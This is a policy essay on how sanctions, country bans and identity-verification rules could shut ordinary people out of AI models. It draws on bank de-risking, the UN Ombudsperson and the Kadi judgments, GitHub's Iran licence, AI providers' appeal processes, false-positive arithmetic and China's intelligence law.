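A narrow measure can hurt many people it doesn't name. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023) describes a study of US sanctions aimed at mines under guerrilla control in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The results suggested that infant mortality rose because families earned less from mining.

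Banks often do similar damage through overcompliance, which means refusing lawful customers because they seem too risky to serve or too expensive to check. A mistake can bring a huge penalty, such as the $8.9 billion that the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States in 2014 for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A bank that earns a few hundred dollars a year from a small charity has little reason to spend thousands checking that the charity's partners in Syria are harmless.

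Banks sometimes stop serving whole countries. A small bank in Somalia has no branch in New York, so it needs an account with a bank that does, known as a correspondent, to send dollars abroad. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Some banks left because the business made little money, but banks withdrew more from countries with weak controls on illicit finance.

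Aid groups have also struggled. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, Sue Eckert and two colleagues found that two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad had trouble with banks. The most common problem was delayed transfers, which affected 37% and can leave a clinic without fuel for its generator. Banks had closed the accounts of 6% and refused to open accounts for 10%.

Migrants face the same problem when they send money home. Merchants Bank of California handled a large share of transfers from the United States to Somalia. In 2015 it closed the accounts of the companies that sent them, which affected Somali families who depended on the money and were not on a sanctions list.

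### Whether AI companies would do the same

Technology companies have already gone further than sanctions required in Iran. NIAC's *The Impact of U.S. Sanctions on Internet Access in Iran*, a report by an Iranian American advocacy group, lists Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean and Apple's App Store among the services that pulled out. Campaigners complained in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Treasury's New General License D2 Advances Internet Freedom in Iran* that companies had withheld even clearly legal products. Jafarbeklou's explanation, much like the one for banks, is that a company would spend far more telling an Iranian student apart from a sanctioned organisation than the student would ever pay it.

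An AI company with a legal duty to know its customers would face a similar calculation. Suppose a translator in Khartoum pays $240 a year, of which $100 remains after computing costs. An automated identity check for $2 would leave $98. If her documents also need an hour of a reviewer's time at $60, the company still keeps $38. But if the law creates a one-in-100,000 chance of a $10 million penalty for admitting her by mistake, that risk costs the company $100 on average, and it would lose money by serving her. These numbers are invented, but they show how a know-your-customer law could lead companies to stop serving a whole country without any official ordering a ban. People on free plans would probably lose access first, because they bring in no revenue.

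An AI company can offer a safer model to a customer it has doubts about, as OpenAI does with its tiers, whereas a bank can't make a suspicious transfer less dangerous. A law that required checks only for the riskier models would not affect the translator. Lawmakers could also protect companies from penalties when a user deceives them despite a reasonable check. That would weaken companies' incentive to catch good forgeries, but without some such protection they would have a strong reason to stop serving difficult countries.

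### People without the right documents

About 800 million people have no official identification, according to the World Bank. Many of them are children or have no internet connection, so the number whom an identity check would keep from using an AI model is much smaller, though it will grow as more people get phones.

Some people who have identity documents still can't verify their identity with Anthropic, because it rejects expired documents and temporary paper IDs. A refugee may have an expired passport that she can't renew without approaching the government she fled, and a paper certificate that the police accept in the country where she is waiting for asylum.

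Face checks also fail some people more than others. A 2024 study for the US General Services Administration tested five commercial identity checks on almost 4,000 people. One wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine applicants, at similar rates across demographic groups. Another rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than others. Poor photographs cause some of these failures. Anthropic allows several attempts and advises trying better lighting or a different document.

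The software can also wrongly accept an impostor. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many face-matching programs did this 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. The rates were highest for people from East and West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. With some products, a Kenyan whose passport is stolen may therefore be more exposed to impersonation than a Pole. Newer programs are more accurate, but a provider would need to test its own system on the people it serves.

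### Anonymity and stored passports

A journalist who asks a model to help analyse leaked police files may not want her real name attached to the conversation. A dissident may want help with a pamphlet that is illegal at home. Under a country ban, both can sometimes use a VPN to get access without giving their names. An identity check could give them lawful access, but it would also create a record linking their passports to their accounts. So although identity checks are more accurate than country bans, they may be more dangerous for these users.

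Identity checks can put ordinary users' personal data at risk. From 2007 South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before they could post comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one of the country's biggest internet companies. The Constitutional Court struck down the verification requirement in 2012, partly because there was little sign that it had reduced illegal posts. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, submitted mainly in disputes about their age.

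In April 2026, some Anthropic users objected to giving a passport and a selfie to Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's identity checks. Investment in Persona by Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Peter Thiel co-founded, added to the distrust. That investment is a weak reason to expect misuse, but with any contractor, the data could be stolen or a government could demand it.

Anthropic says that it collects only the minimum data it needs, doesn't train models on it and doesn't share it for marketing. Persona may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention, and must encrypt it. But on its help page, Anthropic first says that it uses the data only to confirm who people are, then adds its "legal and safety obligations", a much broader purpose. Because Anthropic will also hand over data in response to valid legal process, these promises should reassure a programmer who worries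 about advertising more than a dissident who worries about the state.

Anthropic checks only some accounts, so most users avoid these risks for now. If identity checks replaced country bans, many more people would face them. The privacy-preserving credentials now entering use in Europe would help, because users could prove what a provider needs to know without sending it a passport photo that might leak.

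### The UN's humanitarian exemption

The Security Council's most important remedy for overcompliance is Resolution 2664, which it adopted on 9 December 2022 by fourteen votes to none, with India abstaining. Until then, exemptions from asset freezes differed between sanctions regimes, and an aid agency often had to request one in advance. The resolution permits payments, goods and services that are necessary for humanitarian aid or other basic needs, even if a listed party receives some of them. For example, an agency can pay a port fee to a ministry whose minister is on a sanctions list.

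The exemption covers the UN, its agencies, certain international organisations and aid groups that take part in UN-coordinated relief, along with their staff and contractors. The Council first applied it to the sanctions on Islamic State and Al-Qaida for only two years, because some governments feared that terrorists would divert aid. It removed that time limit in December 2024 with Resolution 2761.

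The resolution covers asset freezes but not export bans, so an agency may still need permission to import a water pump with controlled parts. It also permits banks to process payments but doesn't require them to. Although a bank has one less legal excuse to refuse a charity in Yemen, it can still do so if it finds the charity unprofitable.

AI companies could copy the basic idea by admitting UN agencies, hospitals and recognised aid groups in countries they otherwise exclude. They could verify many of these organisations fairly easily using existing lists of partners in UN relief plans. The hospital programmer would benefit if her hospital qualified, but a student working alone at home would not.

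### The US licence for internet services in Iran

The United States has tried a broader exemption for ordinary people in Iran. A general licence lets anyone carry out a type of transaction that sanctions would otherwise forbid, without applying first. In September 2022, during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody, the Treasury issued General License D-2 for internet services. The licence covered social media, video calls, online learning, automated translation and the cloud services that support them, according to OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. The software had to fall into one of the less sensitive categories of US export control. In May 2024 OFAC moved these provisions into its permanent regulations (OFAC, 2024).

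D-2 also stopped requiring companies to verify that their users' communications were "personal", according to the U.S. Treasury. That requirement had put companies off, and none could have met it at a reasonable cost for millions of Iranians.

Yet Jafarbeklou's tests found Gemini and other services still blocked more than three years later. The licence names several kinds of service but not AI chatbots, so a cautious lawyer may not trust it to cover them. Companies also risk no penalty by staying away. Jafarbeklou argues that their caution breaches an international right to enjoy the benefits of science. This legal claim is weak against American companies, because the treaty that establishes this right binds states and the United States has never ratified it. Jafarbeklou's practical suggestion is better. OFAC could assure particular companies in writing that they won't be penalised for offering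 free scientific tools to Iranians.

Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026) reports that on 24 August 2026 the Treasury suspended five general licences, including those for academic exchanges, conferences and personal money transfers, and allowed about two weeks to wind down existing dealings. It also exposed foreign companies to possible sanctions for significant dealings with Iran's technology sector. In September it suspended several more licences, including one for aircraft safety. The internet licence does not appear in OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026), so it seems to have survived. But companies deciding whether to build a service for Iranians have a new reason for caution, because the government can withdraw an exemption in about two weeks.

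### How GitHub returned to Iran

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, is the closest precedent for an AI company that wants to replace a country ban. In July 2019 it blocked users in Iran because of US trade restrictions, according to The Next Web's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021). In January 2021 it announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) that it had obtained a US licence to offer Iranians all its services, including paid and private ones.

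Rashidi said the effort took two years of work by lawyers and technical staff, who had to convince OFAC that Iranian developers needed GitHub even though most ordinary people never use it. GitHub could argue that open access served the US government's own policy of promoting free speech, since programmers use the site to build tools that get round censorship. It also had Microsoft's financial backing. Rashidi warned that small companies could not afford such an application, and that few others would apply without pressure from campaigners.

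The licence replaced a country ban with something close to a blocklist. According to GitHub, developers in Iran can open accounts and universities can set them up for their students, but people on the US sanctions list and certain government officials remain excluded, and nobody may use the site on behalf of Iran's government. GitHub estimates users' locations from internet addresses and payment history instead of asking every Iranian for a passport, and says it doesn't use nationality or ethnicity to flag them. Users it flags by mistake can appeal with evidence. An official who hides his job can probably open an account, and the US government accepted that risk.

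Payment remained a problem because GitHub depends on outside companies that may refuse Iranian payments. An AI company would have the same problem with paid plans, so a free service would help Iranians more than a licence to sell them paid plans.

Where it has no such licence, GitHub sometimes offers a limited service. Developers in Crimea and the separatist parts of Donetsk and Luhansk can use free public projects for personal purposes, but not private or paid ones. GitHub says it can't legally let restricted users download or delete their own private work. An AI company that closes accounts should also consider that people may lose months of conversations and code along with access to the model.

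GitHub's own AI product shows the limits of the precedent. GitHub's licence reopened code hosting to Iranians, but the company still says its coding assistant, Copilot, may not go to Iran without authorisation. It says this even though it classifies Copilot as a mass-market product that most countries can receive without a licence. GitHub announced that it had restored private projects and paid features to Syrian developers, and given them access to Copilot, after the United States eased its sanctions and export controls on the whole country.

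A government would probably be more reluctant to license a model that can find and exploit software flaws than to license GitHub, because such a model can do much of an attacker's work, while GitHub mainly stores what programmers write. An ordinary model with strict safeguards would be easier to license. Where US law doesn't require a ban, as it probably doesn't for Anthropic's exclusion of Ethiopia or Nicaragua, the company can admit people without a two-year application to OFAC.

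## How a person gets onto a list, and off it again

The Security Council began freezing named people's assets in the 1990s, but until 2006 people on its lists could not apply for removal themselves and had to persuade a government to ask on their behalf. A lawsuit by a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, pressured the Council to improve the process. It later appointed an independent reviewer for one of its lists, and more than two-thirds of the petitions decided since then have succeeded. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer an outside reviewer to the people they refuse.

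### From a government's proposal to a frozen bank account

Suppose France suspects a man in Istanbul of moving money for Islamic State. It can propose his name to the committee that runs the UN's sanctions on Islamic State and Al-Qaida, on which all fifteen Council members sit. The procedure comes from the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023):

1. France should first ask Turkey, and the man's country of nationality, what they know about him.
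2. France sends the committee his name, aliases, date of birth, passport number and other details, with a "statement of case" that sets out the evidence. It can keep parts of the statement confidential, and it can forbid the committee to reveal which country made the proposal.
3. Committee members have ten working days to object. If nobody does, the man is on the list.
4. The committee publishes a short summary of its reasons the same day. Within three working days the UN notifies the countries where he lives and holds citizenship.
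5. Every member state must freeze his assets, refuse him entry and stop anyone from supplying him with weapons. Turkey should also do what it can to tell him.

Silence counts as consent, so a government that barely reads the file approves the listing by doing nothing. A single objection blocks the proposal, though France could then take it to the full Council. A member that wants more time can place a hold, usually for up to six months. If that member hasn't objected by the end of the hold, the committee treats the proposal as approved.

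France doesn't need a conviction or even a criminal charge, because the sanctions are supposed to prevent attacks, not punish crimes. It only has to satisfy the committee that the man is "associated with" one of the groups. No judge looks at the evidence, and the man gets no hearing beforehand, since a warning would give him time to move his money. He will probably learn that he has been listed when his bank card stops working, even if France has named the wrong man.

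### The Kadi case

The committee listed Kadi on 17 October 2001, five weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Two days later the EU copied the entry into its own law, and European banks froze his assets. He denied supporting terrorism, but nobody showed him the evidence.

He sued the EU institutions and lost in 2005. The EU's lower court held that member states had to obey the Security Council, and that it could test the Council's decisions only against the few rules of international law that no state may set aside. It found that the freeze broke none of them.

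On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice reversed that judgment. It said it was reviewing the EU regulation, not the Council's resolution, and that every EU law must respect fundamental rights, even one that carries out a UN decision. The EU had given Kadi no reasons, so he could not defend himself and no court could check whether the freeze was justified. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but left it in force for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. It also accepted that the EU did not have to warn him before first freezing his money and could give its reasons afterwards.

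The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and relisted him in November 2008. The UN alleged, for instance, that he had founded a charity with ties to a forerunner of Al-Qaida. Kadi agreed that he had been one of the charity's founding trustees but denied that it had supported terrorism. He sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. The Commission, the EU's Council of ministers and Britain appealed.

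The Court of Justice dismissed their appeals on 18 July 2013. Most of the allegations were specific enough for Kadi to answer, it found, but the EU had produced no evidence to support them. The judgment set out what EU authorities owe a listed person:

- They must give the person their reasons and consider the reply carefully and impartially.
- If the person disputes the reasons, they must show that at least one of them is well founded and enough to justify the listing. The person does not have to prove innocence.
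- They may ask the court to keep evidence from the person on security grounds. The court can then examine it privately and decide whether a summary would be fair. If they refuse to show it even to the court, the court must decide without it.

By then Kadi was already off the UN list. He had petitioned the new Ombudsperson, and the committee removed him in October 2012, after almost eleven years.

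The 2008 judgment created a serious problem for the Security Council. EU states had a duty under the UN Charter to freeze a listed person's money, but an EU court could now annul the law they used to do it. If courts elsewhere did the same, the Council's lists would bind some banks and not others.

### The focal point and the Ombudsperson

While Kadi's first appeal was pending, the Council set up a "focal point" in the UN Secretariat to receive requests for removal. It dates from December 2006, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024). A listed person can apply directly or through the country where he lives or holds citizenship. The Council asks him to explain why he does not meet, or no longer meets, the criteria for listing, and to attach supporting documents. People can also write to the focal point if a bank has confused them with someone on the Islamic State and Al-Qaida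 list.

At first the focal point did little more than forward each removal request to the government that had proposed the listing and to the governments of the countries where the person lived and held citizenship. If no government recommended removal, the request failed. A person could therefore be listed, and stay listed, because governments said nothing.

In December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment, the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson for the sanctions on Al-Qaida, which now also cover Islamic State. Anyone on that list can petition the office without a government's support. The Ombudsperson normally spends four months gathering information from governments and two months in dialogue with the petitioner, and can extend each stage by up to two months. He then sends the committee a report and a recommendation.

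If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays, though any committee member can still propose removal. If he recommends removal, the name comes off after ten working days unless a member objects. Even if one does, the removal takes effect 60 days after the chair circulates the request, unless all fifteen members oppose it or one refers the case to the full Council, where a permanent member could use its veto. According to the United Nations, the committee had never overturned a recommendation as of May 2024. The process takes roughly eight to thirteen months from petition to decision, plus translation time.

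The UN Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 petitions by 28 March 2025. The committee had decided 105 of them after the full process, granting 72 and rejecting 33, according to the office's *رسالة مؤرخة 28 آذار/مارس 2025 موجهة إلى رئيسة مجلس الأمن* (2025). The committee removed another name in June 2025, according to a press release reproduced in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

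A success rate of 69% suggests that, without an outside reviewer, many names would have stayed on the list for no good reason. It doesn't mean that the committee wrongly listed 69% of the people on its list, because those with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to apply. The Ombudsperson also considers whether the listing is justified now, so someone who helped Al-Qaida in 2003 can come off the list after cutting his ties.

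Few people use the process. Malanjum (2024), a former chief justice of Malaysia who was then the Ombudsperson, reported no new petitions in the previous six months in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*. He thought many listed people might not know they could apply. Lawyers had helped in 64 of the 111 cases accepted by that date. In the two cases he completed during those six months, seven states never answered his office.

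The office also depends on the UN for money. A cash shortage at the UN delayed Malanjum's interview with one petitioner, and the committee had to extend that stage by two months. In March 2025, Malanjum announced his resignation, effective that October. The Council has extended the office's mandate until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

Most people on UN lists can't use the Ombudsperson, because about two-thirds of the entries in April 2023 were under sanctions regimes it doesn't cover. People listed under those regimes, including North Korean officials and Congolese militia leaders, can apply only to the focal point. *Enhancing the legitimacy of UN Security Council sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) argues that this gap still damages the Council's legitimacy.

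The gap persists largely for political reasons. The Council needs the consent of all five permanent members to create another Ombudsperson, and the lawsuits that embarrassed it most were about terrorism. When sanctions target a country at war, diplomats may also want to offer a rebel leader removal from the list in return for signing a ceasefire. An Ombudsperson who looked only at the evidence might take him off too early, or advise against removing him after he had signed. That is a reason to let the Council remove people as part of a deal, but a poor one for leaving someone on a list by mistake.

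In July 2024 the Council improved the focal point instead. Malta, which drafted the resolution with the United States, said the new focal point would engage directly with petitioners, according to the UN Security Council's record of the vote. But the focal point has no equivalent of the Ombudsperson's 60-day rule, so a committee can still keep a name on its list without all of its members agreeing. Sullivan (2025) sees both the focal point and the Ombudsperson as improvised responses to legal criticism that protected the Council's powers. That fits the Council's record of allowing independent review only sparingly, although the people behind the 72 successful petitions gained a great deal from it.

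### Appeals at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Commerce Department

Anthropic handles failed identity checks separately from bans. Someone whose passport photo is blurred can try again and then ask for help through a form. Someone who thinks Anthropic wrongly banned their account can fill in a different form, which goes to the company's own Safeguards team. Anthropic says it may ban an account for various reasons, including repeated violations of its rules, but it doesn't promise on its help page to tell the user which reason applied.

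The Russian passport holders who lost their accounts in October 2026 show why users need to know the reason for a closure. A user who doesn't know it has to guess which accusation to answer. If Anthropic closed an account because of the owner's nationality, the owner could send proof of living in New Zealand, but that proof would be useless if Anthropic suspected the owner of reselling access.

OpenAI publishes the factors it weighs when someone applies for its less restricted cybersecurity tiers, so applicants have some idea of what to send. But its help page doesn't offer a deadline, an appeal or reasons for a refusal. OpenAI gives more detail about how to contest a blocked request. Approved users whose requests the model still blocks can contact support with the error message and a description of the task.

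The Commerce Department's June 2026 annex of approved organisations gave organisations left off it no formal way to apply or appeal. The annex lasted only four days before the controls ended, so an appeal would hardly have had time to start. In a longer dispute this would have been a serious problem, because US export control law exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. A company would probably have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

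| Decision | Are reasons given? | Who decides? | Is there independent review? | How long does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN listing for links to Islamic State or Al-Qaida | Yes, in a public summary | Committee of fifteen states | Yes, by the Ombudsperson | About 8 to 13 months, plus translation |
| Ban by Anthropic | No promise of a specific reason | Anthropic's Safeguards team | None offered | No deadline |
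| Refusal of an OpenAI cybersecurity tier | General criteria only | OpenAI | None offered | No deadline |
| Omission from the June annex | No procedure for giving them | Commerce secretary | None built in | No deadline |

The companies may well be faster than the UN in practice, because a reviewer can restore an account in minutes, but their users have no assurance of that speed.

Appeals also don't help the hospital programmer under a country ban. They correct factual errors, such as a wrong location or mistaken identity, and the provider is right about which country she is in. To get access, she would have to get the rule changed, which is much harder than proving who she is.

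### Rights to reasons and review in the EU

The Kadi judgments bind the EU's institutions, not AI companies, so a user in Europe has to rely on other laws, two of which may help.

The General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. When the regulation permits such a decision because a contract requires it, the person can demand human review, give their own view and contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. A company must normally answer within a month.

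It isn't settled whether losing access to a chatbot is significant enough for the rule to apply. A Dutch appeal court decided in 2023 that losing an account was significant enough for Uber drivers the company had removed for suspected fraud, and it found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A freelance programmer who depends on Claude for her income could make a similar argument, while someone who uses it to plan meals would struggle to. A company can't necessarily avoid the rule by giving the job to a contractor. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a face-match score from Persona.

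The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to give a clear reason when they suspend an account over illegal content or content that breaks their rules. Larger online platforms must also handle complaints free of charge, and users can take a dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions aren't binding. This would come close to an Ombudsperson for banned accounts. But the law was written for social networks and marketplaces, and it is unclear how much of it covers a private conversation with a model. These provisions probably don't cover a ban based on a passport or a company's shareholders, because such a ban has nothing to do with content.

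### How many innocent people a good check flags

An accurate check can still flag more honest users than fraudulent ones. If a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, a check that catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 honest ones. The 24,000 is Anthropic's count of the accounts behind the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. The 10 million, 95% and 1% are assumptions.

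The check catches 95% of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or 22,800. It also flags 1% of the 9,976,000 honest ones, or 99,760. Of the 122,560 accounts it flags, about 81% belong to honest people. Honest accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by more than 400 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

| | 1% of honest accounts flagged | 0.1% of honest accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
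| Fraudulent accounts caught | 22,800 | 22,800 |
| Fraudulent accounts missed | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 99,760 | 9,976 |
| Honest share of all flagged accounts | 81% | 30% |

At a false-alarm rate of about 0.23%, half of the flagged accounts are fraudulent and half belong to honest people. Below that rate, most flagged accounts are fraudulent, but at 0.1% the provider would still flag almost 10,000 honest people.

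Khilar reported that Anthropic puts its false-positive rate for distillation bans below 0.1%. If that rate is the share of honest accounts that Anthropic wrongly bans, a service of this size could still wrongly ban almost 10,000 people. If it is the share of bans that are mistaken, the number would be about 23. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many accounts it bans, how many owners appeal and how many appeals succeed.

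The harm also depends on what the provider does with flagged accounts. If it closes them all, 99,760 honest people lose access at a 1% false-alarm rate. If it asks for identification first, most of them can get back in. If the identity check wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, as one product did in the US government's 2024 study, roughly 10,500 would remain locked out, or about 1,050 if the first check had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Retries and human help would reduce both numbers, but people unwilling or unable to show a passport would add to them.

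The provider could afford to have a person review each appeal. If all 99,760 honest users appealed and each case took fifteen minutes, the reviews would take 24,940 hours, or about fifteen people working full-time for a year. At the 0.1% rate, one or two people could do it. Appeals from fraudsters would add some work. But the provider could not give each case months of correspondence and interviews, as the Ombudsperson does. That office completed 105 cases in nearly fifteen years.

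### How much process an AI company owes

The most serious objection to giving every refused user full reasons and a hearing is that doing so can reveal how misuse is detected. If Anthropic told a distiller that it had noticed three thousand accounts sending requests at the same intervals, the distiller would vary the timing in its next campaign. Governments make the same argument for keeping informants and intercepted phone calls secret.

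The UN's experience suggests a compromise. By March 2025 the Ombudsperson had 22 standing agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified or confidential information, plus a one-off arrangement with another. He can examine sensitive evidence without passing it all on to the petitioner. An AI company could likewise tell a user "we believe you resold access to your account" without describing the signals it relied on, and let a reviewer who wasn't involved in the ban see the rest. The explanation would help an actual reseller only a little, since he probably already knows why he was banned.

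An account used for distillation can do most of its damage within hours, so a ban that had to wait for a hearing would be pointless. In 2008 the Court of Justice addressed the same problem by letting the EU freeze Kadi's money first and explain later. An AI company can likewise suspend an account at once and review it within days. In the meantime, it could let the user download old conversations and code, unless the files themselves are dangerous.

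A private firm can also object that it isn't a government. It doesn't freeze anyone's savings, and a shop can turn a customer away without a tribunal. The objection is fair for a chatbot subscription, since the customer can usually go to a rival. It is weaker when only two or three companies sell a model good enough for the job and all of them use the same identity contractor or government list. When an official orders a company to refuse someone, the refusal is no longer just a private choice. The government should then give the reasons and provide the appeal, because the company can't correct a mistake in the government's order.

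OpenAI has a good case for wide discretion over its most dangerous cybersecurity models. A wrongly approved attacker could do a great deal of harm, and a rejected applicant can still use the ordinary models. Closing an existing account is different because the user may have built a business on it. A specific reason, a second reviewer and a deadline of a week or two would take little effort there and would catch many of the mistakes in the calculation above. Outside review is most worthwhile when the loss is large or the same mistake could affect many people, as when a provider wrongly decides that a company with a thousand employees has Russian owners.

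## Which threats call for a country rule and which for an identity rule

An AI company might ban Russian users to stop ransomware gangs, to keep the Russian army from using its model, to prevent a competitor from copying the model, or to put pressure on Moscow. A rule that works well for one aim can be nearly useless for another.

| Aim | Does the provider know the target in advance? | Does a verified identity reveal the target? | Best fit |
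|---|---|---|---|
| Stop criminals and terrorists | Rarely | Only if the person is already on a list | Identity checks for dangerous capabilities, with monitoring |
| Keep models from a rival state's military and intelligence services | It knows the agencies, but few of the people who might act for them | It may reveal an employer or owner, but not future pressure | Country and ownership rules for the most dangerous capabilities |
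| Stop rival laboratories from copying a model | Usually | Not if they go through resellers | A blocklist of named companies, with an ownership rule and detection |
| Press a government to change its conduct | Yes | No, because the target is the government | Sanctions on officials and state agencies |

### Criminals and terrorists

A provider rarely knows a criminal's name before the crime. It can screen for the terrorists and hackers on sanctions lists, but screening will miss most new recruits. A country ban is a poor substitute because criminals live in every country, and a gang in a banned country can buy an account from a reseller.

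OpenAI made a good case for identity rules when it expanded its cybersecurity programme in April 2026. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access. Suppose someone asks a model to find a way past a hospital's login page. This is routine work if the hospital's security team asks, but the start of an attack if an extortionist does. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two requests, and neither can a country rule if both users are in the same country. A provider that has verified the security team can help it and refuse the extortionist.

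OpenAI also considers it impractical and inappropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wants objective criteria and automated checks that can admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI says its code-scanning tool, Codex Security, has helped fix more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities. This supports giving defenders wide access, but it is little evidence of how well identity checks keep attackers out.

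Identity doesn't reveal intent, which weakens the case for an identity rule. A security tester with a clean ten-year record may be in debt or being blackmailed, and her passport won't show it. OpenAI implicitly accepts this by also asking for "clearer signals of intent" and better visibility into use. It may stop approved users of its most permissive models from opting out of data retention, because it can't look for misuse in records it doesn't keep. Identity rules for dangerous models therefore depend on surveillance, which a firm that handles its clients' secrets may have good reason to refuse.

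Somebody also has to interpret what the surveillance finds. Reddie points out that providers become gatekeepers who must evaluate intent, although their commercial incentives don't always match the public interest. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the US AI policy think tank IAPS, says providers also lack the classified intelligence that would show the full range of threats. A government could give them names, but the people it named would face secret accusations, as Kadi did. Even so, identity checks suit this aim better than country bans, because they make it harder for users to return after a provider catches them.

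### A rival state's army and intelligence services

Country rules make the most sense when the threat is a foreign state. Anthropic argues that companies under the control of authoritarian governments can face legal duties to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. These companies would find it hard to refuse, wherever they operated and whatever their staff wanted.

This argument holds even if the customer is honest. An engineer in Shanghai may give her real name, her real employer and a true account of her project. An identity check can't predict whether an intelligence officer will ask for her login or her results a year later.

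### What China's intelligence law requires

People who make this argument usually cite China's National Intelligence Law, passed in June 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "according to law". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand that help. Officials can also question people and examine their files under Article 16, and commandeer vehicles, buildings and communications equipment under Article 17 (Tanner, 2017, *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*).

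The law doesn't define "intelligence" or explicitly allow anyone to refuse. It punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work but doesn't specify whether refusing counts as obstruction. Companies can complain if an agency exceeds its authority, but perhaps only to the agency itself. Tanner contrasts this with the United States, where companies have gone to court to challenge government demands for information.

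The law may also apply abroad. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling examined its reach in Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019). The firm worked from an English translation and warned that it was not interpreting the law as part of the Chinese legal system. Its literal reading can be compared with Anthropic's published rules:

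| Customer | Does the intelligence law apply, read literally? | Do Anthropic's published rules exclude the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Possibly | Yes, because of its ownership |
| A Shanghai subsidiary of an American company | Yes | Yes, because of its location |
| The American parent company in Chicago | No | No |
| A Chinese citizen who works for a German company in Munich | Yes | No |

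Anthropic's published rules do not exclude the employee in Munich. To exclude her because of the intelligence law, the company would need a nationality rule, which would also exclude every Chinese student in Europe.

Scholars disagree about how far the drafters meant China's intelligence law to reach. A May 2017 draft expressly required enterprises to cooperate, while the final text mentions only organisations and citizens. Tanner sees the change as a concession but doubts it gives businesses much relief, because officials can still approach their staff as individuals. The law firm Mannheimer Swartling thinks the drafters chose a catch-all term to cover every kind of organisation. Carlsson (2025) takes the same view as the firm in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national centre on China.

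Others read the duty itself more narrowly. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that Article 7 may never have required people to actively gather information. He noted that the article has no enforcement mechanism of its own and that the phrase "according to law" brings in limits from other laws. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* identified one possible limit in a later bill, which required security agencies to go through "strict approval procedures" before consulting private data, though the same clause required companies to cooperate. A Chinese law firm also advised the telecoms company Huawei that the intelligence law had no jurisdiction over its foreign subsidiaries or its employees abroad.

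The narrower readings help correct some commentary that overstates the law. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, describes the law as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets, which goes further than the text does. But Daum himself accepts that people in China would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services.

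The law's exact wording may not matter much. Carlsson argues that the law confirmed an existing practice and that the pressure to cooperate comes from the party-state's power and from custom. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* also says that the law codified existing practice, while adding new principles. If the pressure does not depend on the law, Anthropic's concern would be reasonable even if China repealed Article 7.

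But the same point makes it harder to decide whom to exclude. According to Carlsson, people without Chinese citizenship can also come under pressure if they have relatives or property in China. A Danish engineer whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to coerce than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has left. Yet a nationality rule would exclude only the Chinese citizen, and an ownership rule would exclude neither.

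### The people whom no intelligence officer will approach

China's intelligence services will never ask anything of most of the country's roughly 1.4 billion people. The compulsion argument shows that the state could use almost anyone, but not how often it does so or what it would gain.

An officer gains little from a Chengdu dentist's chatbot account, because he can buy similar access from a reseller. He gains much more from a university's approved account for a model that writes working exploits, because that access would be harder to get from resellers. The argument is therefore strong for scarce and dangerous capabilities but weak for ordinary ones.

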